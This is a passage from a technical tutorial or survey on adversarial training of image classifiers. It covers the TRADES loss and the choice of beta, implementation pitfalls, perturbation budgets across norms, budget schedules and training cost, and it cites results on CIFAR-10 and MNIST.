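$$L_{CE} = -\log 0.7 = 0.357$$

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.208$$

The TRADES loss is 0.565 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.61 at $\beta = 6$. The penalty makes up 37% of the first figure and 78% of the second. Standard adversarial training ignores the clean prediction and has a loss of $-\log 0.4 = 0.916$.

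The sizes of these losses say little about how the model will change. For that, we need the derivative of each loss with respect to the scores. The table shows how strongly gradient descent pushes the score of the true class up or down on each image:

| Training loss | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | no push | 0.60 up |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 0.05 up | 0.30 up |
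| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 1.17 down | 1.80 up |

On the clean image, cross-entropy pushes the true class's score up by 0.30, while the penalty pushes it down by 0.246 for each unit of $\beta$. Above a $\beta$ of about 1.2, the penalty has the larger effect, and the model becomes less confident in a correct answer because this brings the two predictions closer together. In a real network both images share the same parameters, so the scores won't move exactly as they do in the table. But the example shows how a large $\beta$ can reduce natural accuracy.

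The true label appears only in the first term. If the model gives the clean and attacked images the same wrong prediction, the penalty is zero and only the cross-entropy corrects the mistake.

### Three checks on an implementation

The first thing to check is the order of the two predictions in the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* all put the clean prediction first, though Zhang and colleagues allow either order. The order is easy to get wrong in the machine-learning library PyTorch, because its KL function takes the logarithm of the second distribution in the formula as its first argument. A developer can check which order a program uses by running it on the three-class example above, where putting the clean prediction first gives 0.208 and the reverse gives 0.234.

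The second thing to check is how the program averages the penalty. By default, PyTorch's KL function divides by the number of classes as well as the number of images. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, this makes a $\beta$ of 6 behave like 0.6, which lowers robust accuracy by several points.

The third check is whether the penalty is a KL divergence. The formula of Zhang and colleagues uses cross-entropy instead, which exceeds the KL divergence by the entropy of the clean prediction (0.802 in the example). Both versions give the same perturbations, but the parameter update can change this entropy, so the cross-entropy version also encourages confident predictions on clean images. The two versions may therefore need different values of $\beta$.

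### How beta changes average accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5, and tested each model with 20 steps of PGD. Lee and colleagues later trained ResNet-18 with values from 1 to 9 and tested it with adaptive auto attack, which is stronger than PGD.

| $\beta$ | Natural (Zhang and colleagues) | Robust, 20-step PGD | Natural (Lee and colleagues) | Robust, adaptive auto attack |
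|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | | |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | | |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 87.8% | 43.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | | |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 85.0% | 48.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | | |
| 6 | | | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| 9 | | | 79.9% | 49.9% |

The first increases in $\beta$ raise robust accuracy by more than they lower natural accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 4.3 points of natural accuracy. In the results of Lee and colleagues, going from 1 to 3 adds 4.9 points and loses 2.8, while going from 3 to 6 adds only 1.2 points and loses 3.0. Going from 6 to 9 loses another 2.1 points of natural accuracy and adds 0.05 points of robust accuracy, which is well within the variation between runs.

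Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Boundary error shrinks as $\beta$ grows, from 44.1 points at $\beta = 1$ to 32.2 at 6 and 30.1 at 9. The gain in robust accuracy stops because natural error also rises. Between $\beta = 6$ and $\beta = 9$, boundary error falls by 2.15 points and natural error rises by 2.10, so robust accuracy improves by only about 0.05 points.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a regularisation weight between 1 and 10 and describe the method as not very sensitive to the choice. This is fair for robust accuracy once the weight is above about 3, but it understates the loss of natural accuracy. That loss also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, probably because the task is easier.

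The best value depends on how often the model will face an attack. If an attacker perturbs a share $a$ of the inputs, the expected accuracy is

$$(1 - a)\,A_{nat} + a\,A_{rob}$$

Based on Lee and colleagues' figures, a $\beta$ of 3 beats 1 when attackers perturb more than 36% of inputs, 6 beats 3 above 72%, and 9 is worthwhile only above 98%. Few systems are attacked that often, but an error under attack may be much more harmful than an ordinary one. If it is ten times as harmful, the first two thresholds fall to about 5% and 20%.

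A developer can sensibly try $\beta$ values of 1, 3 and 6 and compare clean and robust accuracy on validation images kept out of training and testing. Both accuracies are averages over all classes, so they don't show that the least robust class stops improving at a $\beta$ of about 3.

### The result that made TRADES known

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with a published model from Mądry and colleagues, using a wide residual network with 34 layers (WRN-34-10). They attacked both with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031:

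| CIFAR-10 model | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The last row became the headline result: TRADES gained 9.6 points in robust accuracy and lost 2.4 points in natural accuracy. The middle row is less well known but in one respect more impressive, because TRADES was better on both measures. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions and let attackers see only the models' predicted labels. The average perturbation needed to fool the winning entry was 11.4% larger than for the runner-up.

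These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Lee and colleagues trained a much smaller ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and measured 84.7% natural accuracy and 48.7% robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack. This robust accuracy is higher than the 2019 baseline's, despite the smaller network and stronger attack, so much of the 9.6-point gap probably came from how the baseline was trained rather than from its loss.

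### Learning rates, weight decay and weight averaging

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and most schedules cut it sharply near the end of training. Lee and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and divided the rate by ten at epochs 100 and 105. They also trained TRADES with the settings of several other papers, which gives a rough measure of how much the recipe matters. All of these runs used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18:

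| Schedule (epochs that mark its stages) | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100–105–110 | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| 75–90–100 | 82.3% | 48.9% |
| 100–150–200 | 84.1% | 48.9% |
| 100–150–200, with weight averaging | 84.0% | 50.6% |

The first three rows, which differ in more than their schedules, vary by up to 2.1 points in natural accuracy and 0.9 in robust accuracy. A second set of runs on the 100–150–200 schedule, with the remaining settings from another paper, had natural accuracy 0.6 points lower and robust accuracy 0.6 points higher. Differences of this size between two published methods are therefore weak evidence that one has a better loss. Long training also risks robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues.

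Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, which makes the model less likely to fit its training images too closely. Lee and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9. They did not vary the weight decay, so their experiments don't show how much it contributes. A comparison between two training losses should use the same weight decay for both.

Of the improvements in the table, weight averaging adds the least computation. It needs no extra attacks, but it does need memory for a second copy of the parameters. After each update, the program moves this copy a small fraction of the way towards the current parameters. With a typical fraction of 0.001, the copy is roughly an average of the parameters over the last 1,000 updates, or two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The developer then tests and deploys the copy.

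In Lee and colleagues' experiments, weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on STL-10. Natural accuracy fell by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and rose on the other two. By comparison, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 adds 1.2 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowers natural accuracy by 3.0 points. It therefore makes sense to turn on weight averaging before considering a larger $\beta$.

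Adversarial weight perturbation is an alternative that needs more computation. Before each update, the program also shifts the parameters in a direction that increases the loss, and trains the model to do well despite the shift. The aim is to find a solution where small changes to the parameters do little harm, because such solutions tend to work better on new images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) collects results for both techniques on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With WRN-34-10, adversarial weight perturbation reached 85.6% natural and 53.3% robust accuracy, while weight averaging with standard adversarial training reached 87.7% and 52.7%. The figures come from several papers with different settings, so the difference in robust accuracy may not mean much.

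A larger network helps more than any of these techniques. When Lee and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a wide 28-layer network, natural accuracy under TRADES rose from 82.0% to 85.7% and robust accuracy from 49.8% to 54.0%, a combination that ResNet-18 does not reach at any value of $\beta$.

### Pre-training and extra images

A developer with few labelled images can start from a network already trained on a large dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested this with 40 pre-trained networks, six datasets, two losses and three ways of fine-tuning, or 1,440 combinations. The networks had 5 to 90 million parameters. The study measured accuracy on clean images, under attacks in three norms, and under ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow.

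Updating every parameter for 50 epochs worked best overall, and networks pretrained on labelled images in the ordinary way then became the most robust. With only five epochs, or when only the last layer was trained, networks that had already been through adversarial training did clearly better. A short run probably has too little time to build robustness from nothing. Convolutional networks also did better than newer attention-based networks.

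Unlabelled images can also help, and TRADES can use them in two ways. Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty needs no label, so an unlabelled image can contribute to the second term of the loss alone. Alternatively, an ordinary classifier can label the images first so that they can be used with the full loss, as Raghunathan and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier. TRADES gained 7.7 points of robust accuracy in that experiment, several times the effect of any change to $\beta$ above 3.

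Images from a generative model can serve the same purpose when no suitable photographs exist. If the generator produces images of a requested class, that class is the label. The main risk is that the generated images of some classes are poor or lack variety, and so may help those classes less.

### TRADES against standard adversarial training today

Wang and Liu trained ResNet-18 with both methods in the same setup and tested the models with AutoAttack, averaging three runs:

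| Dataset | Standard: natural | Standard: robust | TRADES: natural | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.9% | 46.7% | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.6% | 25.0% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 46.3% | 17.1% | 46.8% | 16.6% |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES was 0.9 points more robust, but its natural accuracy was 3.3 points lower. On the other two datasets, it was 0.5 points less robust. In a repeat of the experiment with attacks measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, TRADES was slightly less robust on CIFAR-10 and about a point more robust on the other two, while its natural accuracy was lower on all three. These results give no general reason to prefer either loss for training a small network from scratch.

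Each TRADES figure in that table is for a single value of $\beta$, so a model with lower natural accuracy and higher robust accuracy may just be at a different point on the same trade-off curve. In the sweep by Lee and colleagues, TRADES at $\beta = 3$ had a natural accuracy of 85.0% and a robust accuracy of 48.6%, against 84.7% and 48.7% for standard adversarial training. The two methods had practically the same average accuracy. The main advantage of TRADES is that the developer can move along the curve by changing $\beta$.

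The evidence for TRADES is stronger in fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that it did better than standard adversarial training overall, and significantly better in networks of 80 to 90 million parameters. Unlike earlier comparisons, the study tuned the training settings separately for each combination, but it trained with a perturbation budget of only 4/255 and concentrated on small datasets. It also found that fine-tuning an already robust network can work better with a different loss from the one used in pre-training. This would favour TRADES, because all five robust networks in the study were pre-trained with standard adversarial training, although they made up only an eighth of the total.

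Wang and Liu also question the principle behind the penalty. They took a model trained by standard adversarial training and measured how far an attack moved its scores on each image. The scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed. They conclude that the model is already consistent enough on the vulnerable images and that the problem is where the decision boundary lies. On this view, pushing the predictions for the clean and attacked images still closer together, as TRADES does, is useless or harmful.

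The measurement only partly supports this conclusion. Images near a boundary tend to have smaller gaps between their scores, so a small change in the scores is enough to change the label. Images far from the boundary often have larger scores, which can change more without affecting the label. The finding could therefore partly reflect the scale of the scores, which is a poor guide to robustness for the reasons given in the discussion of score margins.

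Their proposed remedy has produced some gains, however. It adds a term that encourages the scores to change at a steady rate between the clean image and the attacked one. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training from 46.7% to 48.0% and natural accuracy by 0.3 points. Added to TRADES, it raised natural accuracy by about 0.3 points but reduced robust accuracy by 0.15 points. Combined with standard adversarial training, weight averaging and WRN-34-10, the term reached 86.8% natural accuracy and 55.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly ahead of the 12 other methods in their comparison.

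TRADES is still a strong baseline but no longer the best-performing method. Public leaderboards such as RobustBench are useful for finding good recipes, but you can't use them to tell which loss is better, because their entries differ in network size, training data and schedule. Each of these can matter more than the choice between TRADES and standard adversarial training.

### Computing cost

An ordinary training update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ten attack steps, TRADES needs ten such pairs for the attack and two for the update, plus a forward pass for the clean prediction, so it takes roughly 12 times as much computation. Standard adversarial training with the same attack needs 11 pairs, so choosing between the two methods makes little difference to training time. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times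 slower than ordinary training.

Recomputing the clean prediction at every attack step wastes nine forward passes per update. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, this makes each update take around a quarter longer.

On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs with batches of 128 come to about 39,000 updates and 390,000 attack steps. This is manageable for a small network, and Lee and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics card. Searching for $\beta$ takes far more compute, because trying three values with three random seeds each requires nine runs, which together use about as much compute as 108 ordinary ones.

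Using fewer attack steps reduces computation but can fail badly. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe how training with a single FGSM step can lead to catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises and may exceed natural accuracy. The attack always perturbs by the same amount, so the model can learn to do well only at that distance. They tested one such model, trained at 8/255, with FGSM attacks of different sizes. Its accuracy was still high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255, even though the smaller perturbation should have been easier to resist.

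Their solution is to vary the step size at random and adjust its upper limit as training proceeds. They also propose a warning signal, which compares the direction of the loss gradient at the start of the attack with its direction at the attacked image. Training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation. In one run, the signal began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. They report that the method prevented the collapse in all their experiments. Even so, a developer who cuts the number of attack steps should test the model regularly with multi-step PGD during training, because neither natural accuracy nor FGSM accuracy would reveal the failure.

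## Choosing the perturbation budget

TRADES and standard adversarial training both need a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ before training starts, and most developers use the same one for every image. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat $\epsilon$ as a system specification, the bound within which the model has to be robust. A developer could base it on what the expected attacker can do, or on how large a change people fail to notice. In practice, most copy it from earlier papers so that their results are comparable.

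### What attackers can do and what people notice

An $\ell_\infty$ budget describes an attacker who can slightly change every colour value in an image file. This fits someone who uploads altered pictures to a content filter, but not someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

An attacker who uploads images needs to keep the changes small only if somebody might look at them. If people review the images, the budget should cover the largest change they would miss. If nobody does, the attacker can make larger changes, as long as the picture still shows what it is meant to show.

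Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice perturbations of up to 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest ones but detected larger ones at a "semi-consistent rate". Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness to small budgets deserves more attention, which makes sense when a person checks the images.

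The earlier paper *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) tested whether people could still recognise altered images. It showed 349 people original and altered MNIST digits and had them say which digit, if any, they saw. They could still read the great majority of the altered ones. The distortion limit was 14.29%, or 112 of the 784 pixels. Requiring an altered image to stay readable is a looser standard than requiring the change to be invisible, and the conventional budgets don't all use the same standard.

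### What the conventional budgets rest on

| Images | Norm | Usual budget | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.3 (about 77 levels) | The digit stays readable |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | The change is hard to see |
| Larger photographs | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | Benchmark practice, and smaller changes are harder to see |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 128/255 (about 0.5) | Benchmark practice |

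On MNIST, a change of 0.3 is easy to see, but rounding each pixel still recovers the digit. The pixels are mostly black (0) or white (1), and after the attack a black pixel is at most 0.3 and a white one at least 0.7. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* that at 0.5 the attacker can turn the whole image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

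Addepalli and colleagues consider 8/255 imperceptible on CIFAR-10, but they use half that for SVHN, the house-number dataset, because many of its images have low contrast. For larger photographs, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* describes 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$, 2 in $\ell_2$ and 75 in $\ell_1$ (the sum of all absolute changes) as standard benchmark budgets. Their use as benchmarks is a good reason to report results at these budgets, but it doesn't show that they suit a particular application. A developer with unusual images should look at examples perturbed at several budgets before choosing one.

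### Converting a budget from one norm to another

The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. If an attacker changes each of $d$ colour values by exactly $\epsilon$, the $\ell_2$ distance is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and the $\ell_1$ distance is $\epsilon d$. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 to every one gives

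$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

This is about 3.5 times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by 4/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 6.1, about three times the usual budget of 2. The $\ell_1$ distance is about 2,360, or 31 times the usual budget of 75.

The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets each allow perturbations that the other forbids. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR image, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by 2.3 levels each, 254 values by eight levels each, or a single value by 127 levels. The last change is far outside the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Because neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, no conversion factor turns a robustness result in one norm into a result in the other.

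### Why robustness in one norm does not ensure it in another

A linear model shows the reason. Suppose cat leads dog by a score margin of 0.5. In one model, this margin depends on a single colour value with a weight of 1. In another, it depends on 100 values with a weight of 0.1 each. The distance margins are:

| Norm | One value, weight 1 | 100 values, weight 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
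| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.5 | 5 |

The two models are equally robust in $\ell_2$, but the first is ten times more robust in $\ell_\infty$ and the second is ten times more robust in $\ell_1$. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks therefore favors models that rely on a few strong features, which are the best targets for an attacker who can make large changes in a few places.

In real networks, some robustness carries over to other norms. Addepalli and colleagues used AutoAttack to test a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 56.2% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, 60.7% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, and 37.3% at an $\ell_1$ radius of 5. A smaller network that they trained against $\ell_2$ attacks reached 71.3% at the same $\ell_2$ radius, so training in the matching norm added at least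 ten points even with the smaller network.

One remedy is to train on several norms. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of the network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, another against $\ell_2$ attacks and, optionally, a third on clean images. It keeps a running average of the copies' parameters. Later in training, it periodically resets every copy to this average, which also becomes the final model. Wang and colleagues report better robustness across the two norms than earlier methods achieved. The developer must still choose the norms in advance, and each additional norm needs its own attack during training.

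### Training at one budget and testing at another

Addepalli and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different budgets and tested each model at several. The robust accuracies below are under GAMA, a strong gradient attack with 100 steps:

| Training method and budget | Natural | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 12/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 30.8% | 15.8% |
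| Standard, 10/255 | 79.4% | 49.3% | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Standard, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 19.3% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 20.2% | 10.1% |

With standard adversarial training, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised robust accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points, but it lowered natural accuracy by 16 points and made the model slightly less robust at 8/255. A much larger training budget is therefore a poor precaution for a model that will face attacks of 8/255. Increasing the budget only to 10/255 raised robust accuracy at 16/255 by 2.4 points and lowered natural accuracy by 1.7 points.

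TRADES did worse at every test budget when trained at 16/255, and its accuracy of 10.1% at that budget is no better than always predicting the same class. A different $\beta$ might have helped, so this doesn't prove that TRADES can't work at 16/255. The attack may be part of the problem, since Addepalli and colleagues found that attacks based on the KL divergence, which TRADES uses, were weaker on CIFAR-10 than attacks based on cross-entropy.

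Smaller budgets preserve more natural accuracy. With the fast training method of Teymourian and colleagues, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9% at a training budget of 4/255, 79.9% at 8/255, 72.2% at 12/255 and 67.7% at 16/255. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, presumably at the same budget as in training, fell from 66.9% at 4/255 to 27.1% at 16/255. This fall mostly reflects a harder test, so it doesn't mean that the model trained at 4/255 is the most robust at 8/255.

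Robustness can also disappear just beyond the training budget. Shaeiri and colleagues report that an MNIST model trained with a budget of 0.3 was 91% accurate at 0.3 but only 15% accurate at 0.4. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) calls this a "robustness cliff" and recommends training over a range of budgets. The attack starts with a small budget and multiplies it by a fixed factor until it fools the model or reaches an upper limit, so images that are harder to attack receive larger perturbations.

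The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models in the table declines steadily as the budget grows. Still, accuracy at one budget doesn't show what happens at the next, and testing at two or three budgets takes little compute compared with training.

### Why training can fail at large budgets

A large enough budget can make a constant prediction the best solution. Take a linear model with one input, $x = 1$, and one weight, $\theta$, whose loss is $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$. Without an attack, making the weight more negative always reduces the loss. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can lower the input only to 0.4, so a negative weight still reduces the loss. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can lower the input to −0.2, where a negative weight increases the loss. The best weight is then zero, so the model makes the same prediction for every input.

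*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and proves the general result for linear models. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but the paper's experiments found similar behaviour in them. With large budgets, gradients were small early in training and the networks stayed close to their random starting point. In narrow networks, a layer could end up outputting zero for every image, which makes the prediction constant and stops gradients from reaching the earlier layers.

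Late in training, the difficulty is different. A small change in the parameters can make the attack switch to a completely different perturbation, so the gradient of the worst-case loss $L_\epsilon$ jumps. For smooth networks, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert \nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_2) \rVert \le A \lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert + 2\epsilon B$$

where $A$ and $B$ measure how quickly the gradient changes with the parameters and with the input. The first term vanishes as the two sets of parameters approach each other, but the second does not. The possible jump grows in proportion to the budget, so training at a large budget is less likely to settle.

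Shaeiri and colleagues found that standard adversarial training on MNIST stopped working at perturbation budgets above about 0.35 when it started from random parameters. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made little difference, but starting from a model already trained at 0.3 solved the problem. After five more epochs at 0.4, adversarial accuracy at that budget was 90% and natural accuracy stayed at 98%, so a good solution existed that training from random parameters had not found.

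The same approach was less successful on CIFAR-10, in tests of ResNet-50 with 200 steps of PGD. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 gave 75% natural accuracy and 32% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 87% and 18% for a published model trained at 8/255. Raising it to 32/255 reduced natural accuracy to 33% and gave 16% robust accuracy at 32/255.

### Raising the budget gradually

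A schedule can start with a small budget and increase it during training. Liu and colleagues compared a fixed budget with one that rises linearly from zero to its target and then stays there. The robust accuracies are for the strongest of five attacks on each model:

| Dataset, network and target budget | Natural: fixed | Natural: rising | Robust: fixed | Robust: rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | 98.4% | 98.9% | 80.4% | 83.0% |
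| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | 71.8% | 76.4% | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 81.4% | 81.5% | 42.7% | 44.3% |

The rising budget was never worse, but its benefit varied by network. VGG gained mostly in natural accuracy and ResNet-18 mostly in robust accuracy. Other studies from the same period differ on how much schedules help ResNets.

When the target budget is 16/255, part of the apparent benefit of increasing the budget gradually may come from training on smaller perturbations. Addepalli and colleagues held the budget at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raised it linearly to 16/255 at the last epoch. Compared with a fixed budget of 16/255, this schedule increased natural accuracy from 71.6% to 77.2% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 47.6% to 50.5%, but robust accuracy at 16/255 fell from 25.9% to 24.9%. The schedule's average budget is only 8.5/255, so a fairer test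 would also include a fixed budget between 8/255 and 16/255.

Schedules make the most difference when a developer fine-tunes an ordinary pre-trained network. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested six networks on five datasets. Their schedule starts with clean images, then raises the budget linearly to the target. On a dataset of similar-looking aircraft, a Swin network reached 7.7% natural and 4.8% robust accuracy with a fixed budget of 4/255, and 73.8% and 32.0% with the schedule.

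The fixed budget delayed learning. At 4/255, validation accuracy began to rise after about ten epochs on Caltech, a dataset of varied objects, but only after more than 30 on the aircraft dataset. The schedule's advantage was less clear where training with a fixed budget already worked. On dog breeds, the schedule raised Swin's natural accuracy from 61.9% to 72.7% but lowered its robust accuracy from 26.9% to 24.3%.

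Ngnawé and colleagues favour the schedule in such cases because they also measure "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. On dog breeds, expected robustness rose from 44.2% to 48.5%. The measure is useful when the strength of future attacks is uncertain, but an attacker who can use the whole budget has little reason to use less.

### Matching the attack steps to the budget

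When the budget $\epsilon$ changes, the step size $\alpha$ or the number of steps $K$ must change too. A common choice is ten steps of $\epsilon/4$, so that $K\alpha = 2.5\epsilon$. A colour value can then cross its full allowed range, a distance of $2\epsilon$, with some movement left over. For a budget of 8/255, this means ten steps of 2/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used this setting with the TRADES loss. Redgrave and Czajka also used it on CIFAR-10, but took 32 steps of 1/255 on larger photographs of birds.

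Suppose a developer raises the budget to 32/255 but keeps ten attack steps of 2/255 each. TRADES starts its attack almost exactly at the clean image, so no colour value can move by more than about 20/255, and this becomes the effective training budget. The same mistake in testing makes the model look more robust than it is.

Keeping $\alpha$ at two levels, as Shaeiri and colleagues did for their CIFAR-10 base models, requires 20 steps at 16/255 and 40 at 32/255, which makes training much slower. Scaling $\alpha$ with the budget keeps the training time constant but makes the search coarser. A step of two levels is too large for a budget of 2/255, because a single step takes a value from the centre to the edge and the attack can hardly try anything in between.

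### When the perturbation changes the true label

Adversarial training keeps an image's original label, so it teaches the model a mistake if a perturbed frog really looks like a deer. Addepalli and colleagues show such an image at 16/255 and attribute the large loss of natural accuracy at that budget to these conflicts between label and appearance. They say that at 32/255 attacks change the image's true class in many cases, and robustness has no practical relevance.

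Whether a perturbation changes what an image shows depends on the model under attack as well as the budget. Perturbations that attack an ordinary model tend to look like noise, because the model relies on weak patterns that people ignore. Attacks on a robust model have to change features that people also use, so they are more likely to change what the image shows. Checking a budget only on images perturbed to fool an ordinary model can therefore make it seem safer than it is.

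There is some evidence that the problem already exists at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack against their best CIFAR-10 model, which had a robust accuracy of 74%, and asked people to classify images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, which would limit human accuracy to around 90%. This challenges the claim that perturbations of 8/255 are always imperceptible on CIFAR-10. It also means that up to about ten of the model's 26 points of robust error may not be real mistakes.

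Most images attacked at 8/255 do keep their label, so models with a robust accuracy near 50% can still improve a lot before they reach a limit near 90%. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are also much further apart than the budget, as the discussion of the accuracy trade-off explained. This distance is weaker evidence that attacked images keep their label, because an image can look like a deer without matching any deer in the dataset.

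Addepalli and colleagues instead change what the model learns from large perturbations. Above 12/255, their method alternates between two kinds of training batch. In one, the attack must keep the image perceptually similar to the original, and the model learns to leave its prediction unchanged. In the other, the attack can change the image's appearance, and the model learns to match a blend of its predictions on the clean image and on a more strongly perturbed one. The clean prediction's share of the blend falls to 80% by the end of training.

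With the same rising budget, these changes raised natural accuracy from 77.2% to 80.2% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.5% to 51.4%, but lowered accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 from 24.9% to 22.7%. Some of that drop could be legitimate, if the model now changes its prediction when a perturbation changes the true label. However, accuracy also fell by 0.9 points under Square, a gradient-free attack that Addepalli and colleagues consider label-preserving, so the method seems to lose a little real robustness too.

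They also found that low-contrast images change their label at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. A budget of 16/255 may be reasonable for a dark ship against a bright sky but too large for a grey bird against grey branches, so a single $\epsilon$ for the whole dataset is a compromise.

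## Training that adapts to each example's margin

A single perturbation budget treats every training image alike, although some are much closer to the model's decision boundary than others. An attack with a budget of eight levels pushes an image three levels from the boundary far onto the wrong side, but it never moves an image 20 levels away as far as the boundary. Several methods therefore adapt the training to each image by changing either how far the attack may move it or how much it counts in the loss.

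### Too large for some images and too small for others

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) illustrates the problem with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird. Changing each pixel value by at most eight levels can make the bird look like a deer. A model that labels every image within that range "bird" must misclassify some real deer. But a clear picture of a deer still looks like a deer under perturbations well beyond eight levels, so the usual budget is too small for it.

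*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect with two classes separated by a straight line that is at least 1.75 units from every point. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 finds almost the right line. With a budget of 4, it can't classify every point correctly under attack, so it gives up on some and learns a badly tilted line.

They also trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with three training budgets and tested each model with a budget of 0.01, or 2.6 pixel levels. Robust accuracy on the training images was above 99% for all three models. On the test images, it fell from 69.8% with a training budget of 0.01 to 66.0% with 0.03. A larger training budget can therefore lower robust test accuracy even when the model fits its training data almost perfectly.

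Balaji and colleagues go further and claim that the eight-level balls around images of different classes overlap. Two such balls can overlap only if their images are within 16 levels of each other, but Yang and colleagues found no differently labelled pair in the CIFAR-10 training set closer than 54 levels. Any overlap must therefore involve images that nobody collected, which makes the claim hard to check.

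Every method in this section also shares a limitation, which is that it estimates how close an image is to the model's current boundary, not how close the image is to looking like another class. An image may be near the boundary because it is ambiguous or because the model has learnt it badly. A smaller budget is sensible in the first case, but in the second it requires the least robustness on the images where the model is weakest.

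### How lowering one loss increases the distance margin

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, from Ding and colleagues, tries to increase each image's distance margin $d_\theta(x, y)$ directly. Its objective is

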